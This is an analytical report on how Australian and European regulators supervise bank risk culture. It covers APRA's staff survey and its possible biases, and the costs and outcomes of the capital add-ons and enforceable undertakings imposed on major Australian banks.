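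Two of his 76 recommendations dealt directly with examining culture. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Culture and governance at heart of misconduct*, Recommendation 5.6 asked financial firms to assess their own culture and governance as often as reasonably possible, fix any problems and check whether the changes had worked. Recommendation 5.7 asked APRA to build a supervisory programme aimed at building cultures that reduce the risk of misconduct. It also asked APRA to choose its reviews based on risk and to assess what in a firm's culture drives misconduct.

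Hayne's idea of supervising culture was fairly demanding. Allens' *What this means for culture* explains that he wanted supervisors to identify a firm's deficiencies, show them to the firm, agree on changes with it and then supervise them. This is closer to the Dutch approach than the self-assessments are, because the supervisor makes its own diagnosis. Hayne acknowledged that APRA would need more resources, and Bright Law's *Australian Prudential Regulation Authority response to Financial Services Royal Commission* notes that APRA's work on this recommendation depended on funding.

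He also recommended a review of APRA's capabilities, which Samuel led in 2019. AICD's *Capability Review of APRA calls for organisational and cultural change* reports that the reviewers thought APRA had a strong record on financial stability but needed to focus more on governance, culture and accountability. Their conclusion is consistent with that of the Commonwealth Bank inquiry, but it is not fully independent support because Samuel had worked on the inquiry the year before.

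In November 2019, APRA announced a programme on governance, culture, remuneration and accountability (GCRA). It promised to "scale up significantly" its work in these areas and, ideally, to prevent problems as well as deal with existing ones (APRA, 2019). The programme built on the inquiry, the self-assessments and APRA's earlier reviews of risk culture and pay (Hilder and Standen, 2019, *APRA's new approach to governance, culture, remuneration and accountability risk*).

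APRA had set out much of the plan in May. It would review risk culture at a wide range of firms, chosen by risk, and hold boards to account for fixing the problems it found. It would also tighten its rules on pay, clarify what it expected of boards and work with the government to extend personal accountability rules from banks to the other industries it regulates. The November programme added consultation on making risk governance self-assessments a lasting requirement, according to Bright Law's *APRA's approach to transforming governance, culture, remuneration and accountability*. Boards had judged themselves generously in 2018, so APRA would still need to check these assessments against other evidence.

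### How this differs from the Dutch method

The Australian exercises began for different reasons from a Dutch examination, and different people made the diagnosis:

| | Dutch examination | Commonwealth Bank inquiry | Australian self-assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | DNB's view of the risk, sometimes before any incident | A series of public scandals | Problems at another firm |
| **Who makes the diagnosis** | DNB's psychologists and other specialists | An outside panel, with APRA staff and consultants | The firm's board, often with consultants |
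| **Main evidence** | Interviews, surveys and observation of a board meeting | Documents, interviews, focus groups and a survey | Whatever the board chooses |
| **Publicity** | DNB reports to the board and publishes general lessons | APRA published the full report | APRA published common themes and a list of the firms |

After a scandal, examiners know which decisions to investigate, and the bank can hardly claim that nothing is wrong. Commonwealth Bank cooperated fully, which may have been easier because most of the criticism of the board concerned the period before it appointed a new chair in 2017. But the inquiry began four years after the first Red audit report, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were to a director who was reading about dozens of other problems. DNB can act earlier, but it then has to persuade a board that may see no need to change.

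Publishing the report gave 36 other boards a detailed example to compare themselves with, which a confidential Dutch examination can't do. Many used their self-assessments to distance themselves from that example by denying that they were complacent or insular. A board may find it easier to discuss confidential findings honestly, but outsiders can't check whether the findings are fair or whether the bank acts on them.

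The inquiry also took far more staff time. If half of its 28 team members worked on it full-time for six months, it took seven person-years, compared with about one for a Dutch examination. APRA could not run an inquiry like this for every firm.

The panel had a larger team than Dutch examiners have, but unlike them, it did not list observing live meetings among its activities. It relied on papers, minutes and people's memories. Observing meetings may not have added much. People told the panel that the chair of the risk committee and the chief risk officer worked so closely together that others felt the real meeting had taken place beforehand. An observer could easily have missed that, as DNB's examiners did at the Dutch bank whose board settled its disagreements before they arrived.

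## Can a staff survey measure risk culture?

APRA could not run an inquiry like the one into Commonwealth Bank at every firm, and boards had assessed themselves generously. In 2021, it began surveying employees directly about risk culture. By November 2022, it had sent the survey to more than 230,000 staff at 61 banks, insurers and pension funds. Stuart Bingham, who managed APRA's work on governance and culture, gave these totals in his speech *The power of "Why"*. A survey covers firms much faster than DNB's examinations do, but it collects only what employees are able and willing to report.

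### Ten dimensions and about 40 questions

APRA distinguishes two influences on risk culture. Risk behaviours are observable actions, such as a manager setting an example or a team discussing risk at every meeting. Risk architecture is the set of formal structures, including systems, policies and committees.

APRA's risk culture team developed a framework of ten dimensions in late 2019. Roe, who led the team, writes in *APRA's evolving approach to transforming risk culture in Australia* that APRA then trained more than 150 supervisors, about two-thirds of the total, to use it. The 2021 pilot survey had about 40 questions, each belonging to one dimension. The later version for banks had 32 core questions, and APRA lists three or four for each dimension. The grouping below follows APRA's definitions of the dimensions and is approximate, since "risk capabilities", for example, covers both skills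 and computer systems.

| | Dimension | A typical statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly behaviour** | Leadership | My manager sets a good example on risk |
| | Decision-making and challenge | The organisation encourages constructive challenge |
| | Communication and escalation | I can safely speak up |
| | Risk capabilities | I have the right training to manage key risks |
| | Alignment with purpose and values | Colleagues act according to our stated values |
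| **Mostly architecture** | Risk culture assessment and board oversight | I know that someone regularly monitors our risk culture |
| | Risk appetite and strategy | I know how much risk I can take in my role |
| | Risk governance and controls | Our processes for controlling risks work |
| | Responsibility and accountability | People here are clear about the risks they answer for |
| | Performance management and incentives | People who manage risk well get recognition |

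The score for a dimension is the percentage of respondents who agree or strongly agree with its statements. In the pilot, APRA sorted the firms into the top quarter, the middle half and the bottom quarter for each dimension. These groupings show how a firm compares with its peers but not whether its culture is good enough. APRA's *Transforming risk culture* notes that even the top-ranked insurers had room to improve on all ten dimensions.

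Some statements fit the framework poorly. For example, one of the three on risk capabilities is about the organisation's commitment to its employees' wellbeing. An employee could agree with it because the bank offers generous parental leave, and that would raise the bank's score for managing risk.

### What employees reported

| Round | Institutions | Staff invited | Response rate | Failed the attention check |
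|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2021 | 10 general insurers | about 11,600 | 62% on average | 20% |
| October–December 2021 | 18 banks and other deposit-takers | about 165,500 | 42% at the five largest, 59% at the others | 6% and 7% |
| By November 2022 | 33 insurers and pension funds | at least 50,000 | – | – |

The attention check was a question with an obvious correct answer, and in the pilot APRA discarded the responses of everyone who got it wrong. Of the staff invited, 62% responded and 20% of those failed the check, so APRA had usable answers from roughly half of the people it invited.

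In the pilot, the insurers scored lowest on risk governance and controls, decision-making and challenge, and responsibility and accountability. Opinions varied most on responsibility and accountability. Underwriters and customer service staff were among the most negative, while people in financial control, legal, compliance and risk were the most positive on all ten dimensions. APRA thought the control staff's jobs might explain their optimism. The control staff were also partly rating their own work, since they helped run the controls that underwriters disliked.

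Bank employees gave high marks for communication and escalation, and for how their bank set and monitored its desired risk culture. The second score may be slightly inflated, because answering a survey about risk culture makes it easy to agree that someone monitors it. Employees gave lower marks for the clarity of responsibilities and the effectiveness of risk management frameworks. APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* (2022) connects these weaknesses with the failings at Commonwealth Bank.

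The five largest banks and the foreign-owned banks had similar scores, while regional banks, mutual banks and credit unions scored lower on every dimension. APRA attributes this to the larger firms' complexity and more mature risk management. That may be right, but employees of large banks may also give higher scores because they hear more about risk frameworks and find the survey's statements more familiar.

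The differences between staff groups are more informative, because they compare people who answered the same questions about the same banks. Hilder and Doherty (2022), in *APRA cautions banks against 'complacency' on risk*, list the percentages who agreed:

| Statement, paraphrased | Executives | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| We have committed enough resources to improving risk management | 76% | 58% of legal, risk and compliance staff |
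| Our processes for overseeing risks are effective | 82% | 75% of legal, risk and compliance staff |
| The organisation encourages constructive challenge | 85% | 76% of staff who manage nobody |
| I can safely speak up | 95% | 87% of staff who manage nobody |
| People here admit their mistakes | 76% | 68% of staff who manage nobody |
| The organisation encourages us to escalate risk issues promptly | 97% | 95% of staff who manage nobody |

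The largest gap, 18 percentage points, was about resources. Executives set the budgets and control staff work within them, so each group has a stake in how it answers. Still, executives should want to know why control staff think they are short of money or people.

Among technology employees, 81% agreed that people were clear about their responsibilities, nine percentage points lower than in some other departments. A supervisor could follow this up by asking the bank who is responsible for its main computer systems.

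Differences between banks were larger still. On average, 87% of executives agreed that people understood the three lines, but the highest and lowest banks were 42 percentage points apart. The lowest scored about 50%, according to Guerdon Associates' *APRA – Bank Risk Culture survey implications* (2022). Some of that spread may be chance, because executive teams are small. In a team of ten, one person changing their answer moves the score by ten points.

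### The people who don't answer

The survey was voluntary, and 58% of employees at the five largest banks did not respond. APRA still called the response rates "fairly high" and took them as a sign that staff were engaged. Whether the missing answers matter depends on which employees did not respond.

Suppose three banks each have 1,000 employees, of whom 800 feel safe to speak up and 200 don't. The true score at every bank is 80%. Half of the people who feel safe reply at each bank, but the others behave differently:

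| | Replies from the 800 who feel safe | Replies from the 200 who don't | Response rate | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 400 | 100 | 50% | 80% |
| Bank B | 400 | 50 | 45% | 89% |
| Bank C | 400 | 150 | 55% | 73% |

At Bank B, employees who feel unsafe are afraid to answer the survey, while at Bank C they are keen to use it to complain. The banks are equally safe, but their reported scores differ by 16 points, and the response rates barely reveal the problem. Bank B could rank in the top quarter and Bank C in the bottom.

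APRA could correct for some of the bias that arises when staff don't reply. If few technology staff reply, for example, it can give more weight to those who do. Weighting doesn't help if the frightened people in every department stay silent. To detect that, APRA would need to persuade a random sample of the silent employees to answer, then check whether their views differ from those of the staff who replied first.

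Fear can also make the employees who do reply answer less honestly. APRA anonymised the responses, and employees may trust a regulator more than their own managers. But APRA gave firms detailed reports and analysed the results by business area, so someone in a small team might still worry about being recognised. The question about speaking up is particularly vulnerable, because employees who are afraid to speak up have the most reason to hide it, and their answers matter most.

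Staff may find it safer to describe their colleagues than themselves. Among non-managerial bank staff, 87% agreed that speaking up was safe, but only 68% agreed that people admit their mistakes. Embarrassment or pride could explain part of the difference. Even so, a supervisor who looked only at the first figure would judge the culture too favourably.

### Agreement and complacency

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In the bank survey, agreement was the favourable answer to all 32 core statements, so someone who ticked "agree" every time would give the bank a perfect score. The attention check only catches people who aren't reading the statements. APRA could have reversed some of them, for instance by asking whether people in a team keep bad news from their manager. If the tendency to agree is equally strong at every bank, it inflates all the scores without changing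 the ranking, which is a reason to compare banks instead of relying on the percentages.

Comparison helps less with complacency. In the Commonwealth Bank panel's own survey, most staff said the bank had made their responsibilities clear, even though important systems had no owner. APRA uses almost the same wording about responsibilities in its survey for banks. The staff may have answered truthfully, since each person can understand their own job while nobody is responsible for a process that crosses several departments. The statement about the three lines is better at detecting that problem, but it still depends on employees noticing it.

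Employees judge their firm by the standards they know. If a bank trains its staff to look for weaknesses, they may find more and give the bank a lower score the following year, even though its culture has improved. A rising score could mean that staff have stopped looking for weaknesses. Setting a target for the score is therefore risky, especially if managers' bonuses depend on it.

### How supervisors use the scores

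APRA says that the results are employees' views, not its own assessment, and that a survey alone is not enough to judge a firm's risk culture. Its supervisors consider the scores alongside reports of rule breaches, the firm's progress in fixing the weaknesses identified in its self-assessment, and their own meetings with the firm. All of this informs a rating in the Supervision Risk and Intensity (SRI) model, which APRA introduced in 2020 to decide how closely to supervise each institution. Risk culture is one of the model's items.

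Other evidence is especially useful when a score is high. If 90% of employees think the controls work but internal auditors keep finding serious faults in them, the supervisor has reason to suspect complacency. For selected firms, APRA's specialists can then carry out a "deep dive" review, which combines interviews with directors and staff, focus groups, documents and a separate survey.

Guerdon Associates, a pay and governance consultancy, suggested that APRA was willing to raise a bank's capital requirement based on the survey. APRA's own description does not support this. But if managers believed it, they would have a strong reason to encourage favourable answers.

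APRA found some support for the survey's accuracy. For most banks, it saw a "clear correlation" between the results and its supervisors' experience. Areas with low scores were often ones where supervisors had already found problems. This evidence is quite weak, because APRA gave no figures and its supervisors could see the scores when they made the comparison. A survey is also most useful where it contradicts what supervisors believe, and APRA did not report how often that happened or who turned out to be right.

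A better test would be whether low scores in 2021 predicted which banks later had serious failures. APRA has the data to check this, but outsiders can't because APRA anonymised the banks in its published charts.

### What happened after 2022

Roe had expected APRA to run the survey regularly, and Bingham hoped it would show over time whether firms were improving. In November 2022, APRA still saw value in repeating it but had not decided when or how often. APRA does not appear to have run it again since. Nor does it appear to have published the results for the 33 insurers and pension funds, which it had promised to do within months. APRA's *Governance Review*, a discussion paper from March 2025, cites the survey results as evidence of good practice without giving their date. APRA's plans for 2026–27 do not mention the survey.

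The published results can't show whether risk culture has improved, because the two rounds with detailed results covered different industries and APRA revised the questions between them. The fall in the attention-check failure rate from 20% to 6% or 7% suggests that the quality of the answers changed too. The Australian Banking Association's *APRA's Definition of Risk Culture* (2021) records that two of the dimensions also had different names in May 2021, "shared values" and "risk culture assessment". New names alone would do little harm to a comparison, but for a fair one APRA would have to ask the same banks the 2021 questions again.

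APRA now relies on its supervisors' judgement, with the SRI model as their central tool. Chris Gower, an APRA executive director, told Starling Insights that supervisors use the model to assess governance, culture, pay and accountability at every institution, in more detail at the largest. In February 2025, APRA rated governance risk as acceptable or better at 68% of the larger institutions and as "significant", the worst grade, at 8%. The model lists governance separately from risk culture, so these figures are only a rough guide to risk culture.

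In 2025, APRA found a "reactive risk culture" at ANZ, one of the five largest banks. FX News Group's *APRA accepts Court Enforceable Undertaking from ANZ for weaknesses in risk management* mentions years of reviews and meetings with the bank but no survey. ANZ's employees received the questionnaire in 2021, and their answers could show whether they had already noticed the weakness.

Boards also remain responsible for forming their own view of their firm's risk culture. APRA's draft standard from June 2026 listed overseeing that culture among the duties a board cannot delegate, according to Allens' *APRA's most significant governance reforms in years are now open for consultation* (2026). APRA finalised the standard on 26 November. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to APRA's *Changes to governance* (2026).

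## What sanctions follow when governance or culture fails?

When a bank doesn't fix weaknesses in its governance or culture, APRA has three main tools: capital add-ons, enforceable undertakings and licence conditions. Since 2018, it has used at least one of them on each of Australia's four major banks (Commonwealth Bank, ANZ, NAB and Westpac) and on Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, a smaller lender.

### How the three tools work

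A capital add-on raises a bank's minimum capital by an amount that APRA sets. Unlike with a fine, the bank pays APRA nothing, and its shareholders still own the capital. APRA imposed add-ons of A$500 million each on ANZ, NAB and Westpac, and told them the add-ons would last until they had completed their planned repairs and closed the gaps listed in their self-assessments (APRA, 2019).

An enforceable undertaking starts with an offer from the bank. Once APRA accepts the offer, a court can hold the bank to it. ANZ's undertaking, which APRA (2025) accepted in April 2025, has five steps:

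1. An independent reviewer looks for the root causes of the weaknesses, including the behaviour behind them, and checks whether the bank's existing repair work deals with them.
2. The bank writes a plan to address the causes.
3. An independent reviewer monitors how the bank carries out the plan.
4. When the bank believes it has finished, a responsible executive, the chair of a board committee or both sign an attestation. This is a written statement to APRA that the bank has done the work and "substantially achieved" its targets.
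5. The bank makes named executives answerable for the plan and takes it into account in their pay.

APRA can impose a licence condition without the bank's agreement. The condition becomes part of the bank's authority to operate, so a bank that ignores it breaches its licence. APRA imposed Bendigo's conditions under the Banking Act 1959, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Conditions on banking authority 2026 Bendigo and Adelaide Bank* (2026). They require much the same as ANZ's undertaking: a repair plan, an independent reviewer and an attestation, in this case from the board.

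### What an add-on costs

APRA applies a capital add-on by increasing a bank's risk-weighted assets. If a bank must have capital worth 8% of these assets, each extra dollar of required capital means adding $12.50 of risk-weighted assets (1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5). An add-on of A$500 million therefore increases risk-weighted assets by A$6.25 billion, even though the bank has made no new loans. When APRA removed a A$500 million add-on from Westpac, the bank's risk-weighted assets fell by A$6.25 billion, according to Westpac's *Removal of operational risk capital overlay* (2025).

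Banks usually hold more capital than regulators require. In June 2025, ANZ's Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital, the highest-quality kind, was 11.9% of its risk-weighted assets, according to its *2025 Basel III Pillar 3 Disclosure* (2025). To keep that ratio after its risk-weighted assets increase by A$6.25 billion, a bank needs about A$744 million of extra CET1 capital.

This is expensive for shareholders because they expect a higher return than lenders do. Suppose a bank replaces A$744 million of debt with shareholders' money. Shareholders want 10% a year, and the debt cost 5%, or 3.5% after company tax at 30%. The difference is 6.5%, so the add-on costs about A$48 million a year. Other assumptions change the result:

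| | Extra capital | Return shareholders want | After-tax cost of debt | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A$500 million | 8% | 3.5% | A$23 million |
| Middle | A$744 million | 10% | 3.5% | A$48 million |
| High | A$744 million | 11.5% | 3.5% | A$60 million |

In the low case, the bank adds only the A$500 million and lets its ratio fall. The high case uses roughly the return on tangible equity that ANZ (2026) reported for its third quarter. The true cost could be lower, because extra capital makes a bank safer, so its investors may accept a lower return.

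ANZ made a cash profit of A$3.78 billion in the six months to March 2026, according to Business News Australia's *ANZ profit surges 70pc to $3.65 billion*. At that rate, A$48 million is about 0.6% of a year's profit.

### Why ANZ's figures don't match

ANZ has announced how much each add-on lowers its CET1 ratio in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A$500 million lowered the ratio by 18 basis points, according to ANZ's *APRA to apply additional operational risk capital requirement* (2019). ANZ's *APRA to apply additional capital overlay* (2024) estimated 6 basis points for A$250 million, and ANZ (2025) gave 5 basis points for another A$250 million.

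The 2019 add-on was twice as large as the 2025 one, so its effect should be halved to 9 basis points before comparing it with the 5 in 2025. ANZ had also grown, partly by buying Suncorp Bank in 2024, and a fixed amount has less effect on a bigger bank. ANZ's *2025 Basel III Pillar 3 Disclosure* (2025) for March lists CET1 capital of A$55.2 billion and risk-weighted assets of A$469.0 billion. Increasing risk-weighted assets by the full A$3.1 billion that corresponds to a A$250 million add-on lowers the CET1 ratio from 11.78% to 11.70%, or by about 8 basis points.

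Most of the remaining gap comes from a rule that took effect in January 2023. Large banks calculate many of their risk-weighted assets with their own models, which usually give lower results than the regulator's standard method. Under the rule, the total can't fall below 72.5% of the standard result. ANZ's own calculation came out below this floor, so the floor determined its total. Adding A$3.1 billion to the standard result therefore raises ANZ's total by only 72.5% of that, or A$2.3 billion, and its ratio falls by just under 6 points. The last point of the gap may be due to rounding or a different reference date.

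An add-on of A$250 million affects a bank at the floor about as much as one of A$180 million would affect another bank. The discount may be a bit smaller, because ANZ disclosed in June that the increase in the floor was A$2.7 billion.

### How long the add-ons lasted

| Bank | First add-on | Highest amount | Halved | Removed | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | May 2018 | A$1 billion | November 2020 | September 2022 | 4 years 5 months |
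| NAB | July 2019 | A$500 million | – | March 2024 | 4 years 8 months |
| Westpac | July 2019 | A$1 billion | July 2024 | October 2025 | 6 years 3 months |
| ANZ | July 2019 | A$1 billion | – | – | More than 7 years so far |
| Bendigo | December 2025 | A$50 million | – | – | About 1 year so far |

### Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank gave its undertaking, and APRA imposed the A$1 billion add-on, when the inquiry's report was released in May 2018. APRA approved the bank's plan for carrying out the 35 recommendations that June. The bank appointed Promontory, a consultancy owned by IBM, as independent reviewer and published thirteen of Promontory's progress reports between October 2018 and October 2021, so outsiders could follow the work.

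APRA halved the add-on in November 2020 because of the bank's progress. The bank completed its plan in September 2021, and Promontory confirmed that it had met every target. APRA kept the remaining A$500 million for another year while it checked whether the improvements would last (APRA, 2022). Removing the rest of the add-on raised the bank's CET1 ratio by 15 basis points, according to Commonwealth Bank (2022).

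Promontory had also been cautious about what the bank had achieved by 2021. It called completing the programme the "short game" and sustaining the results the "long game", Banking Day's *CBA completes remedial action plan* reported.

### NAB and Westpac

NAB had the simplest case. It completed the repairs that followed from its self-assessment, and APRA removed the bank's A$500 million capital add-on in March 2024 (APRA, 2024). In its announcement, APRA said it was satisfied but did not explain how it had checked the repairs or mention an undertaking or an independent reviewer.

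Westpac started with the same A$500 million add-on in July 2019, but APRA doubled it to A$1 billion that December because of concerns about how the bank governed risk. After an APRA investigation, Westpac gave an enforceable undertaking in December 2020 and hired Promontory as its reviewer. APRA halved the add-on in July 2024, when Westpac had largely carried out its programme, and then did more checks.

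APRA (2025) removed the rest in October 2025. It warned that even effective programmes "may continue to identify legacy issues". That is reasonable, since a bank that looks harder for old problems will find more of them. But it makes the programme's success harder to judge, because a new scandal could mean the programme is working or that it has failed.

### ANZ

ANZ's 2018 self-assessment contained ten key findings on culture, accountability and governance. The bank's repair programme ran for several years under the A$500 million add-on, but APRA did not see significant improvement. In 2022 and 2023, while the add-on was in force, ANZ misreported bond trading data to the Australian Office of Financial Management, the government's debt manager. Staff in its markets business also behaved poorly.

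In August 2024, APRA raised ANZ's add-on to A$750 million and required an outside review of its markets business (APRA, 2024). ANZ was by then the only major bank whose add-on APRA had neither reduced nor removed. APRA told the bank in a letter, *Prudential Concerns and Supervisory Requirements* (2024), that it had not made enough progress to justify a reduction.

The consultancy Oliver Wyman carried out the review over five months. It surveyed 3,400 employees, interviewed more than 110 and read over 1,400 documents. ANZ's summary of the findings begins by describing a positive culture in which staff were broadly willing to speak up, and mentions no evidence of widespread misconduct. Further down, it reports that some leaders had not taken enough responsibility for non-financial risk. APRA thought the review supported its concerns, partly because Oliver Wyman had warned that other parts of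 the bank might have similar weaknesses.

In April 2025, APRA raised the add-on to A$1 billion and accepted ANZ's undertaking. It had concluded that ANZ's existing programme would not solve the problem even if the bank completed it. An independent expert then studied the whole bank and found six root causes, including unclear accountability, inconsistent use of risk policies and projects delivered in a "mechanical" way. The expert also described a "good news culture" and a generally positive atmosphere that could turn into complacency, insularity and reluctance to challenge colleagues.

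This is close to what Laker and colleagues found at Commonwealth Bank seven years earlier. ANZ may really have had the same weaknesses, which would fit its 2018 self-assessment. But the Commonwealth Bank report has also become a template, and a consultant who knows it well may notice complacency more readily than a problem nobody has described before.

APRA approved ANZ's new plan on 7 November 2025, according to ANZ (2025). The plan contains 151 activities, which the bank must design, put into practice and then make routine. In its *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2026), Promontory judged the programme on track but still at an early stage as of 31 March 2026. By then, ANZ had submitted two of the 58 design activities, and Promontory had confirmed one as complete. ANZ aimed to finish most of the others by the end of September.

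ANZ's own ratings were less favourable. It rated the whole programme amber, mainly because the changes were extensive and the deadlines tight. It was also short of specialists. It rated the culture workstream amber and the risk frameworks and processes workstream red. In August 2026, ANZ told investors that it was on track to deliver the plan.

### Bendigo

Bendigo reported suspected money laundering at one branch to AUSTRAC, and the consultancy Deloitte found significant deficiencies in how the bank managed money laundering risk. In December 2025, APRA (2025) imposed a A$50 million capital add-on and ordered a root cause analysis of non-financial risk across the bank.

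Deloitte's second report was more critical than its first, finding that Bendigo did not have a reliable view of its legal obligations, main risks or key controls. Several years of work under a bank-wide programme called BEN+ had not fixed this. APRA (2026) responded in August by imposing the licence conditions and keeping the add-on. Bendigo and Adelaide Bank announced another multi-year programme the same day in *Regulatory matters and a summary of unaudited FY26 results* (2026). *APRA v Bendigo and Adelaide Bank* (Beaton, Murray and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bank had also just admitted breaching accountability rules over a 2023 cyber attack and agreed to an A$8 million penalty.

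APRA did not explain why it chose licence conditions over an undertaking. It praised Bendigo's cooperation, so the bank would probably have agreed to one. Conditions may be faster, or APRA may have wanted to avoid negotiating with a bank whose last programme had failed. In September 2026, APRA again combined conditions with an A$50 million capital add-on, this time at ING's Australian bank. *APRA slaps ING with capital add-on over liquidity failures* (Martin, 2026) reported that ING had overstated its liquidity for years.

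### Are the add-ons large enough to matter?

The direct cost of a capital add-on is small for a major bank. Under the middle assumptions, ANZ's A$1 billion add-on costs its shareholders between A$70 million and A$97 million a year, depending on whether the capital floor applies, or about 1% of profit. The add-on would have to be about A$4 billion to A$5.5 billion to cost 5% of profit.

ANZ didn't need to raise new money either. In June 2025, with the full A$1 billion add-on in force, its CET1 ratio was about two percentage points above the regulatory minimum and buffers, a surplus of roughly A$9 billion. The add-on mostly reduced how much ANZ could lend or return to shareholders.

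The ANZ case suggests that an add-on alone may not be enough, since ANZ improved little in five years under one. But NAB had an identical add-on and completed its repairs to APRA's satisfaction. We can't tell how much the size of the add-on mattered, because there are so few cases and three of the four major banks also had undertakings. It is also unclear how much the banks would have repaired without an add-on, since they were under pressure from the royal commission too.

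An add-on is also meant to absorb losses, and A$500 million is more substantial for that purpose. It could still fall short in a serious case of misconduct, since Rabobank's Libor fine alone was larger.

Fixing the failures can cost a bank much more than the capital add-on. Bendigo's A$50 million add-on costs its shareholders perhaps A$5 million a year, if its capital ratio is similar to ANZ's. The bank expected to spend A$70 million to A$90 million over three years on fixing its money-laundering controls, according to Quartr's *Bendigo and Adelaide Bank (BEN) H1 2026 earnings summary*. That is at least A$23 million a year, excluding the wider programme that its licence conditions require.

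An undertaking can also take up a lot of management's time. Capital Brief's *APRA increases ANZ’s capital overlay on bad bond behaviour* reported that Azib Khan, an analyst at E&P Capital, considered Westpac's undertaking a key reason for its four years of operational underperformance and expected the same risk at ANZ. ANZ did not expect its undertaking to have a material effect on costs. If Khan is right, though, bank boards have more reason to fear the undertaking than the add-on.

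The add-on still gives a board a public, dated sign that the regulator is dissatisfied, and the clear goal of getting it removed. ANZ's chairman, Paul O'Sullivan, promised to complete the work and have the add-on removed "as quickly as possible". This goal is useful if the board can achieve it only by changing how the bank works, but it would encourage banks to produce paperwork if APRA removed add-ons once the paperwork was finished.

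### Does a finished plan mean that behaviour has changed?

A bank can complete every activity in a plan without changing how its people behave. For example, it can set up a new committee whose members are as deferential as those on the old one. Bendigo's BEN+ and ANZ's earlier programme both ran for years without fixing the main weaknesses.

APRA seems aware of the problem. At Commonwealth Bank and Westpac, it waited about a year after the main programme ended before removing the last A$500 million. A year is long enough to see whether new committees keep meeting and new controls keep working, but probably too short to test whether executives will challenge each other after several years of high profits. Their failure to do so was the original problem at Commonwealth Bank.

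The independent reviewer is the other safeguard, but the bank hires the reviewer. Promontory has reviewed Commonwealth Bank, Westpac and ANZ, and a firm that relies on such contracts may hesitate to be harsh. ANZ first hired it in 2022. Capital Brief reported that Promontory was positive about the bank's progress on non-financial risk during the bond trading scandal. This doesn't prove Promontory was biased, because a reviewer checking milestones can easily miss misconduct on a trading floor. APRA could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the reviewer itself and billing the bank.

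In its 2026 report on ANZ, Promontory wanted the bank's risk staff to test whether risk outcomes had improved, not just whether activities had been completed, and warned against sacrificing quality to keep to the schedule. But some of ANZ's measures of success were still "to be defined", and the bank had not settled when it would consider the programme finished. Its only measure for the objective of prioritising what matters most tracked whether key programmes were healthy and running to plan, which they could be even if the bank was prioritising the wrong things.

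Unfinished measures also weaken the attestation. The signatory must state that the bank has substantially achieved its targets. If the bank defines those targets late or loosely, the attestation is easier to sign and harder to challenge.

The best available evidence that a bank can sustain such changes comes from Commonwealth Bank. More than three years after APRA removed the bank's add-on, Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) found that the bank had kept its improvements in all 15 areas examined. The review found no evidence that the old complacency had returned, but warned that continued financial success could make the bank less attentive again.

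The review has clear limits. Commonwealth Bank commissioned it, and Promontory was checking whether results it had approved in 2021 had lasted. Promontory relied on information from the bank, several weeks of meetings and observation of several risk committees. The published summary contains no figures on complaints, losses or overdue repairs.

The 2018 inquiry is a better starting point for such a test because it recorded how the bank behaved before the repairs. A reviewer could check again how long serious audit findings stay open, whether committee members see the full audit reports, and how many complaints the bank examines for wider problems, then publish the results. The bank would find it much harder to improve on these measures through paperwork alone, although improvement would not prove that the add-on or the undertaking had caused it.

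## What has the European Central Bank done about risk culture?

The European Central Bank (ECB), best known for setting euro-area interest rates, has also supervised the area's largest banks since 2014. These banks operate under the company laws of 21 countries, whereas APRA supervises banks in only one. In 2024, the ECB tried to set out in a guide what it expected of banks' risk culture. It dropped the guide in June 2026, but its examiners still look at culture.

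### Joint teams and yearly scores

The ECB directly supervises around 110 banks, according to Investment Officer's *EU court auditors notes ECB failings bank supervision*. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and supervisors from national authorities such as DNB. The national authorities supervise the smaller banks, and the ECB oversees that work.

The team's findings go into a yearly review called the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB SREP review findings and supervisory priorities for 2026–2028* (2025), the 2025 review covered 105 banks and looked at their capital, liquidity, profitability, governance and risk management. Scores run from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). After the review, the ECB can raise a bank's capital requirement. It can also set "qualitative" requirements, which oblige the bank to fix a particular weakness, often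 by a deadline. The ECB's capital requirement reflects the whole review, including governance, whereas APRA publicly ties its add-ons to named failings.

In the European Central Bank's 2022 review, 73% of banks scored 3 on governance, on a scale where 4 is the worst, according to *Effective management bodies* (2023) by Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board. *ECB Annual Review Raises Governance Concerns* (Starling Insights, 2023) reports that the ECB required 76% of its banks to address weaknesses in governance or risk management that year. Ineffective boards were still among the reasons for the weaker scores in the 2024 review, according to the consultancy Iason (2025).

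### How culture enters the review

EU law requires supervisors to include a bank's "corporate culture and values" in the review. But the ECB has no powers over consumer protection or money laundering, the areas where most of the Commonwealth Bank scandals occurred. It can consider money-laundering problems only as evidence of how well a bank is governed.

The joint teams start with documents, such as pay policies, codes of conduct and board minutes. They also interview directors and managers, and occasionally observe board meetings. Elderson (2023), in *Treading softly yet boldly*, says the observers look at which subjects cause tension, which ones the board neglects, and whose opinion counts most. He contrasts a chief executive who asks for different views with one who thanks everybody for their attention, assumes they agree and moves on.

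A board can prepare for such a visit, as one Dutch bank's board did. The ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) says directors may challenge executives outside meetings, but it still calls for substantial debate in the meetings and minutes that prove it. Outsiders can then check the minutes, but boards also have a reason to stage debates for the record.

If the team finds weaknesses, the ECB can send inspectors into the bank. In 2023, it was also testing "deep dives" into risk culture at a few banks. Whistleblowers also provide information. Of the reports that European supervisors assessed in 2025 and could classify by subject, 63% concerned internal governance, according to Starling Insights' *ECB Publishes First Annual Whistleblowing Report* (2026).

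It is harder to tell how much of this comes from DNB. Its method has been used abroad since 2014, and DNB writes that the European system has incorporated it. Yet in 2023, Elderson still treated it as an open question whether the ECB should start using the insights of organisational psychologists as DNB does. Both accounts can be right if specialists used the Dutch method at selected banks while most joint teams worked without it. The draft guide clearly shows Dutch influence, because the ECB uses the same three levels as DNB's iceberg model: behaviour, group dynamics and a "collective mindset".

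### What the reviews of boards found

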